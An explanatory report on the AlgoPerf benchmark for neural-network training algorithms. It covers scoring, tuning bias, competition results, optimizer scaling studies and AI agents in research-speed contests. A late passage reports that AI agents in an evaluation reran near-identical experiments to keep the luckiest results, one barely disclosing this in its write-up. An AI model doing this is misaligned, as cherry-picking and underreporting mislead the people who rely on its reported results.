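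MLCommons, the industry consortium that also runs MLPerf, opened the first AlgoPerf competition in November 2023. It allowed only five trials per search, which reduced the compute needed and left less room to tailor settings to the eight workloads. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes version 1 of AlgoPerf, which uses newer hardware and has tighter limits.

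| | 2023 paper | First competition | Version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main workloads | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Processors | 8 V100 | 8 V100 | 4 A100 |
| Time limit for ResNet-50, external tuning | 17.5 hours | 17.5 hours | 13.9 hours |
| Time limit for Conformer (speech), external tuning | 28.3 hours | 17.0 hours | 12.1 hours |
| Self-tuning limit, relative to external | 3 times | 3 times | 1.5 times |

The competition also relaxed Conformer's target word error rate from 7.8% to 8.6% to fit the shorter time limit, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

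### Who tunes the baseline?

Dahl and colleagues point out that the inventors of a new method can weaken a baseline without being dishonest, for example by picking a learning-rate schedule that happens to suit their method. Careless experiments also take less work and tend to produce the most impressive results. A competition gives each entrant a reason to tune their own method well, and each method serves as a baseline for the others.

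A competition doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Dahl and his Google colleagues submitted three entries, and the team that won under external tuning included Mike Rabbat of Meta, a co-author of the 2023 paper. According to MLCommons' results page (*AlgoPerf*), the working group's chairs and their organizations could not receive prize money. MLCommons offered a $25,000 prize for external tuning but none for self-tuning, partly because competing entries came from organizations connected to the chairs.

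To combine results from several workloads, AlgoPerf uses a performance profile. For each workload, divide an entry's time by the fastest entry's time to get a ratio r. The profile ρ(τ) is the share of workloads on which the entry's ratio is at most τ. An entry that is fastest on half the workloads has ρ(1) = 0.5, and the curve rises as τ allows slower finishes. The score is the area under this curve up to a cut-off, scaled so that the maximum is 1:

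$$B = \frac{1}{r_{\max}-1}\int_1^{r_{\max}} \rho(\tau)\, d\tau .$$

The cut-off is 4, so each workload earns a credit of (4 − r)/3, or nothing if the entry fails or takes at least four times as long as the fastest. The score is the average credit. Suppose only two algorithms, A and B, compete on three workloads:

| Workload | A's time | A's credit | B's time | B's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 1 | 12 hours | 0.93 |
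| 2 | 10 hours | 1 | 20 hours | 0.67 |
| 3 | fails | 0 | 10 hours | 1 |
| Score | | 0.67 | | 0.87 |

A is faster on two of the three workloads, but B wins because it finishes all of them. The cut-off determines how much reliability counts. With a cut-off of 1.5, B would score only 0.6 on the first workload and 0 on the second, and A would win by 0.67 to 0.53.

An algorithm's score also depends on which other algorithms are in the comparison. Suppose the comparison also includes an algorithm C that finishes the third workload in 2 hours and fails the other two. B now takes five times as long as the fastest algorithm on the third workload and loses its credit for it, so its score drops to 0.53. A stays at 0.67 and moves ahead of B, although neither algorithm has changed.

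Similarly, one entry in the competition trained the molecule workload so quickly that several others lost their credit for it. The organizers' baseline was within the cut-off on the main workload, but it took more than five times as long as that entry on the held-out variant. Kasimbeg and colleagues changed the cut-off and found that most entries kept their ranks. Dahl and colleagues recommend comparing raw training times to track progress from year to year, because scores don't measure absolute speed.

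The same scores show how a tuning protocol can create a difference between optimizers. NadamW scored 0.85 and AdamW 0.60 when Dahl and colleagues tuned the momentum coefficient, but both scored 0.60 when it was fixed at the usual 0.9. Ordinary and Nesterov momentum had supplied the targets for three of the eight workloads, with 200 trials each, but both scored zero with 20 trials from a search space. Dahl and colleagues attribute the zero scores partly to the search spaces they built and say the result is not a general verdict on momentum.

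### Cost, scale and targets

Much of the evidence on AlgoPerf's weaknesses comes from the people who run it. The most practical weakness is the computing time it requires. Dahl and colleagues estimated that tuning and scoring one entry under the 2023 external rules could take about 23,000 hours on the benchmark machine, or more than two and a half years. The competition's changes reduced this to an average of 3,469 hours per entry, or almost five months. MLCommons also had the organizers score submissions instead of requiring entrants to report their own results, so that researchers without such resources could take part. But a researcher who wants to test an idea between competitions still has to find the computing resources to do so.

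Dahl and colleagues had proposed screening entries on three workloads that need little computation. Kasimbeg and colleagues found that this would have identified the weak entries but could change the other rankings substantially. Removing a single workload from the full set changed the rankings much less, and the winners stayed the same in all but one case. Kasimbeg and colleagues suggested repeating each search three times instead of five, which would cut the computation by 40%.

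The workloads are also small. The 2023 set had no language model, and version 1 added one with a time limit of about nine hours on four processors under external tuning. The results don't show whether the fastest algorithm would also be fastest on a model that takes weeks to train. Kasimbeg and colleagues cite a comparison by Wen and colleagues (2026) in which the optimizer Muon did best in shorter training runs of language models, but SOAP and another method overtook it in longer ones. Using a single machine also restricts each workload to a narrow range of batch sizes, and the best optimizer can change with batch size. Dahl and colleagues acknowledged both limits in 2023 and suggested adding other hardware classes later.

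They also accepted that any target is somewhat arbitrary. In the 2026 results, Muon rose from sixth place to first when the organizers made every target 12% easier. Easing every target by the same percentage helps far more on some workloads than on others, so the experiment changed the workloads' relative difficulty as well as the general standard. With targets 10% easier, the NadamW baseline needed only about 5% of its original time on the advertising workload, compared with about 75% on the language model. The experiment still shows that Muon came close to several of the original targets without reaching them, and near misses earn no credit in AlgoPerf. A user who could accept slightly higher error might reasonably prefer Muon to the official winner.

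The published targets and time limits also make the entrants' task easier than a real one. Someone with a new problem doesn't know what error is achievable or how long to train, and has to decide both before choosing a learning-rate schedule.

### Can the algorithm be separated from the model?

AlgoPerf's rules depend on separating the training algorithm from everything else. Part of that separation is hard to enforce when the measure is wall-clock time, because a skilled programmer can make the same mathematics run faster. Entrants may use either PyTorch or JAX, and the gap between these programming frameworks could reach 60% before the organizers modernized the PyTorch code. They later reduced most differences to within 12%. In the 2026 results, the PyTorch and JAX versions of the leading algorithm still reached the target on different sets of workloads. On three of the original eight workloads,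 preparing the data took longer than computing the updates, which favours optimizers that need more computation, because they can do it while the processors would otherwise be idle.

Batch normalization blurs the boundary further. This layer rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and variance in the current batch, and it keeps running averages of both for evaluation. Schedule-Free AdamW, an optimizer that needs no preplanned learning-rate schedule, computes gradients at one set of parameters but uses a different, averaged set for evaluation. Its original entry collected the running averages at the first set, so they did not fit the second, and progress on ResNet-50 stalled. Version 1 gives entrants more control over the running averages. A revised entry recalculates them at the averaged parameters every third step, and it trained ResNet-50 stably but still missed the target.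 The original entry stalled because of how the optimizer interacted with batch normalization, not because of the update rule alone.

The modded-nanogpt challenge, a contest in training a language model quickly, lets entrants change the model and the optimizer together. That is sensible if the only aim is to get a good model sooner, but the results can't show which change produced the gain. AlgoPerf fixes the models, so its results can isolate the effect of the training algorithm, but this favours established methods. As Dahl and colleagues acknowledge, popular models developed alongside popular training algorithms. Unsurprisingly, Adam works well on networks that people designed while training with Adam. A new algorithm might make a different kind of network practical, and a benchmark with fixed models wouldn't measure that benefit.

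## How much progress has AlgoPerf found, and what does that mean for forecasts?

AlgoPerf has ranked training algorithms twice, and both times the gains over a well-tuned older method were modest. The first competition drew 18 submissions from 10 teams, and Kasimbeg and colleagues published the results in 2025. A second report, dated September 2026, ranked 13 self-tuning entries on nine workloads.

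### The first competition

Distributed Shampoo won under external tuning. In its basic form, if $G_t$ is the gradient for a weight matrix $W_t$, Shampoo keeps two running sums and uses both to adjust the step:

$$L_t = L_{t-1} + G_t G_t^{\top}, \qquad R_t = R_{t-1} + G_t^{\top} G_t, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, L_t^{-1/4}\, G_t\, R_t^{-1/4} .$$

The sums record how the gradients in different rows and columns vary together, which Adam does not track. These matrix roots take a lot of computation, so the distributed version divides the work among processors.

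On average, the winning entry trained in 28% less time than the baseline, a tuned NAdamW, making it about 1.4 times as fast. It was the fastest entry on only two of the eight workloads, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest entry. It won because it reached seven of the eight targets.

To get the 28%, Kasimbeg and colleagues divided Shampoo's time on each workload by the baseline's and took the geometric mean of the ratios. If an algorithm missed a target, they assumed it would have succeeded just after the time limit. Neither Shampoo nor the baseline reliably reached the ResNet-50 target, so that workload counts as a tie. Excluding that workload, the saving is about 32%.

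This method is lenient towards failures. The entry CASPR Adaptive crashed on the advertising workload and missed the target on Conformer, a speech model. The baseline had used 94% and 90% of the time limit on those two, so the failures count as only 6% and 11% slower than the baseline. CASPR Adaptive came third in average speed, 24% faster than the baseline, although it earned credit on just four workloads. AlgoPerf's official score, which gives no credit for a missed target, is better at separating reliable algorithms from erratic ones.

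Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning track. It keeps a running average of the parameters instead of lowering the learning rate, so the user need not decide in advance when training will end. With a single setting for all workloads, it took 8% less time than the self-tuning baseline, which no other self-tuning entry beat. It took 28% less time on an image classifier but 35% longer on DeepSpeech, a speech model.

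Dahl and his Google colleagues submitted one of the losing entries. It tried three NAdamW settings one after another, with the time for all three counted, and took 2.8 times as long as the baseline on translation. Schedule-Free AdamW took 10% less time than the external-tuning baseline on the seven workloads both finished, even though that baseline had five trials per workload.

### The 2026 ranking

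The second report covers only self-tuning. Schedule-Free AdamW won again, in a revised version, but it reached just six of the nine targets. These are some of the results that Kasimbeg and colleagues published:

| Rank | Entry | Score | Targets reached | Time to language-model target, as share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schedule-Free AdamW, revised (PyTorch) | 0.57 | 6 | missed |
| 2 | AdEMAMix, new mechanism almost inactive | 0.52 | 6 | 38% |
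| 4 | NAdamW baseline from the first competition | 0.45 | 5 | 43% |
| 6 | Muon (PyTorch) | 0.42 | 4 | 32% |
| 12 | AdEMAMix, new mechanism active | 0.25 | 3 | 27% |

AdEMAMix adds a second, much slower average of past gradients to Adam's. The second-place entry phased in this slower average over 500,000 steps, but the workloads have planned lengths of only 8,000 to 113,000 steps. The slower average therefore had little effect, and the entry was essentially a well-tuned AdamW. Another entry phased it in over 60% of each workload's planned length, so that it did take effect, and came twelfth. A paper that reported only the second-place result could easily have credited the new mechanism for a result that came from good tuning.

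The winner's lead over the old baseline is also fragile. It disappears when the 2025 averaging method is applied to the published 2026 times. If the language model, which the winner failed to train to the target, is left out, the winner takes about 10% less time than the baseline. The JAX version of the same algorithm did reach the language-model target, in 32% of the limit, so the failure doesn't show a problem with the method in general.

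Easier targets changed the ranking substantially. Muon rose from sixth to first when the organizers eased every target by 12%. With targets 10% easier, the AdEMAMix entry with the active slow average climbed from twelfth to second, and the one that behaved like AdamW fell from second to seventh.

### What one setting costs

Muon averages past gradients, as momentum does, and then replaces the resulting matrix $M$ with

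$$O = M\,(M^{\top}M)^{-1/2} .$$

This makes all the matrix's singular values equal to 1, which makes the update equally strong in every direction it affects. Computing this exactly would be slow, so Muon uses a polynomial approximation.

Kasimbeg and colleagues ran 100 settings of each of four optimizers on all nine workloads to find out how much such methods depend on tuning. They scored each run by dividing the time limit by the time to target, so a score of 2 means the run reached the target in half the time allowed. If a run didn't reach the target within the limit but looked likely to within twice the limit, they used its projected time.

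| Optimizer | Best setting for each workload | Best single setting | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.973 | 0.927 | 47.0% |
| NAdamW | 1.509 | 0.989 | 65.5% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.403 | 0.583 | 41.5% |
| DiLoCo | 1.279 | 0.786 | 61.4% |

Whether Muon or NAdamW is faster depends on how much tuning is allowed. Muon is 31% ahead if the user can tune it for each workload, but 6% behind if it must use one setting for all of them.

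The case of DiLoCo is less clear, because much of its robustness may come from a narrower search space. DiLoCo takes a series of AdamW steps and then a momentum step based on their combined result. Only 1% of its settings failed badly, compared with 70% or more for the others, and Kasimbeg and colleagues call it the most robust of the four. But its learning rates varied by a factor of about 3, while NAdamW's varied by a factor of 500.

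Comparing two Muon entries shows more directly how much tuning affects scores. The JAX entry scored 0.28 and the PyTorch entry 0.42. Kasimbeg and colleagues changed one factor at a time and found that the hyperparameters accounted for 0.11 of the 0.14 gap. Switching frameworks and dividing Muon's matrix calculations among the processors together added about 0.03.

### From speedups to forecasts

Neither results paper draws conclusions about the overall pace of AI progress, so what follows is an inference from their measurements. Many forecasts treat algorithmic progress as a multiplier on computing power. If algorithms need half as much computation for the same result, a fixed stock of chips does the work of twice as many. If a forecast overestimates that multiplier, the error compounds from year to year.

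Suppose three papers each report a new method that trains twice as fast as the same baseline, and that the three gains are independent. A forecaster who multiplies them gets a factor of 8. But suppose careful tuning would have made the baseline 1.6 times faster. Each method's real advantage is then 2/1.6 = 1.25, and together they give 1.25³, or about 2. Someone who had been using the untuned baseline would gain a factor of about 3.1 in all, but a factor of 1.6 would come from tuning, which doesn't require any of the new methods.

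The best-known estimates, however, come from evaluations of many models, not from multiplying papers' claims. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research group Epoch AI, collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It fitted a formula in which a model's loss depends on its size, the amount of training data and the year. Its measure of algorithmic progress is the effect of the year with the other two held constant. The study estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months). Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold reduction per year.

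A weak baseline in an optimizer paper can't inflate this estimate, because the estimate doesn't use the paper's claimed speedup. But the effect attributed to the year includes everything that improved over time apart from model size and the quantity of data, such as cleaner data and better tuning. If developers tuned their models badly in 2015 and well in 2022, the difference appears in the formula as better algorithms. That is a reasonable way to describe the past, since developers really did get more from their computers, but it is riskier as a forecast because there is little left to gain from tuning once everyone does it well.

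The 2.8 per year and Shampoo's 1.4 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the trend is exaggerated. AlgoPerf fixes the model and the data, so it excludes new architectures, better datasets and better choices of model size, all of which the trend includes. It measures hours on one machine rather than the number of operations. The 1.4 also isn't an annual rate. Shampoo dates from 2018 and the ideas behind NAdamW from about the same time, so there is no obvious number of years to spread the gain over.

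Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to connect the two kinds of evidence. Earlier estimates implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models and measured the loss of efficiency, which explained less than a factor of 10 of this gain. A survey of other innovations added another factor of less than 10. Most of the rest came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, the type behind today's language models. The advantage of transformers grows with the amount of computation, so small experiments understate it. Counting such effects, they could explain 6,930-fold of the gain. Small-scale tests like AlgoPerf's may therefore understate or overstate the value of a better optimizer, depending on how its advantage changes with scale.

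### Do optimizer gains last as language models grow?

Papers on new optimizers had typically claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Several had taken their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made a model with 100 million parameters train up to twice as fast, a gain as large as those typically claimed for the new optimizers.

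They then compared eleven optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they adjusted one hyperparameter at a time until no change helped. They measured each optimizer's speedup by how much more training data AdamW would need to reach the same loss. No optimizer achieved a speedup greater than 1.4 times. The best ones all used whole matrices, as Shampoo and Muon do, but their speedup over AdamW shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where Muon was no longer significantly faster than NAdamW. A curve fitted to their results predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

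For a model of fixed size, computation is roughly proportional to the data used, so these speedups are easier to compare with the trend than AlgoPerf's. If computation needs halve every eight months, a one-time speedup of 1.4 equals about four months of progress, and 1.1 equals about one month. These estimates may be too high because Wen and colleagues measured data use rather than time, and matrix methods can add up to 10% to the time per step, which would cancel a speedup of 1.1.

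The decline with scale is in dispute. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that Muon, SOAP and Shampoo keep an advantage of about 1.4 over well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, provided that the learning rate and weight decay follow suitable rules as the model grows. Wen and colleagues set out to fix unequal tuning, but their own study may suffer from it. Instead of fully tuning their largest models, they predicted the settings from smaller ones, and they checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. If the prediction was worse for Muon, some of its apparent decline is a tuning error. Neither study tested models near the size of the leading commercial ones.

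The length of training and the batch size also affect which optimizer is best. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. On their smallest models with small batches, a version of Muon was best after 1 billion tokens, but AdEMAMix was best in longer runs, and AdamW narrowed the gap to Muon. They warn that methods that win short speed contests may not be best at realistic training lengths. AdEMAMix and another optimizer, MARS, were also the best on their 720-million-parameter models.

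Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found Muon clearly better than MARS. They attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. The most carefully tuned runs by Semenov and colleagues used batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier gradients, which favor methods that average out the noise. On larger models the batch sizes were closer, but Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, some of them carried over from smaller models. Wen and colleagues found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked better. Two careful studies published in the same month disagreed on which new optimizer is best, and someone who read only one of them would have struggled to see why.

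### Speed contests for AI researchers

Forecasts increasingly depend on whether AI systems can speed up AI research, and training-speed contests have become a way to test this. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested whether models could reproduce known improvements from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public race to train a small language model. The models struggled even with detailed hints.

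A year later agents were setting records. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. The better one reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* then tested 18 models without internet access. The tuned baseline they started from took 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of that gap, and Opus 5 came second with 2,920.

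Kasimbeg and colleagues object that the main nanoGPT contest lets entrants change the model and the optimizer together, and that its training runs are short. Only the objection about short runs applies here, because the agents competed on a separate track where they could change only the optimizer, its schedules, the initialization and some hyperparameters. The model has 124 million parameters and trains for about 3,000 steps, and Prime Intellect itself has no strong conviction that the resulting methods would work at scale. The track also measures training in steps rather than time, so it doesn't penalize an optimizer for slow steps.

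The test guards well against lucky results. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times with fixed random seeds and beat the target by a margin that chance would produce about once in a thousand attempts. The comparison between models is weaker because their runs differed in length. Fable 5's best run lasted 8.7 days, while some others lasted less than a day. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had reached 3,010 steps, closing 41% of the gap, and Opus 5 was close behind at 3,045.

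None of the agents found a fundamentally new method. The best ones retested old ideas whenever the recipe changed, removed parts that had stopped helping and estimated the noise before trusting a small gain. Dahl and his coauthors criticize human research for lacking these habits. An agent that has them is useful, but a record made of many small adjustments is weak evidence that it can invent a fundamentally new method like Muon.

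InnovationEval, from Epoch AI, tests invention more directly, though it is not a speed contest. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test that gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to devise a technique for improving an already trained language model. The test compared their techniques with a method recently invented by humans, which neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique slowed training, and at equal time it achieved 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

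Both agents also repeated nearly identical runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper did better but still didn't match it. The evaluation uses a single invention as its standard, so it can't show how often agents would fail on others.

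Experts no longer have a clear lead in designing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight research problems and had a separate, fixed coding agent run their experiments. A model that matches the best human expert's score with half the computation gets a multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5 got 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. But when Sherburn measured the same models by their final scores, performance doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. If these trends continued for two years, the multiplier would grow about 256-fold and the final scores about threefold.
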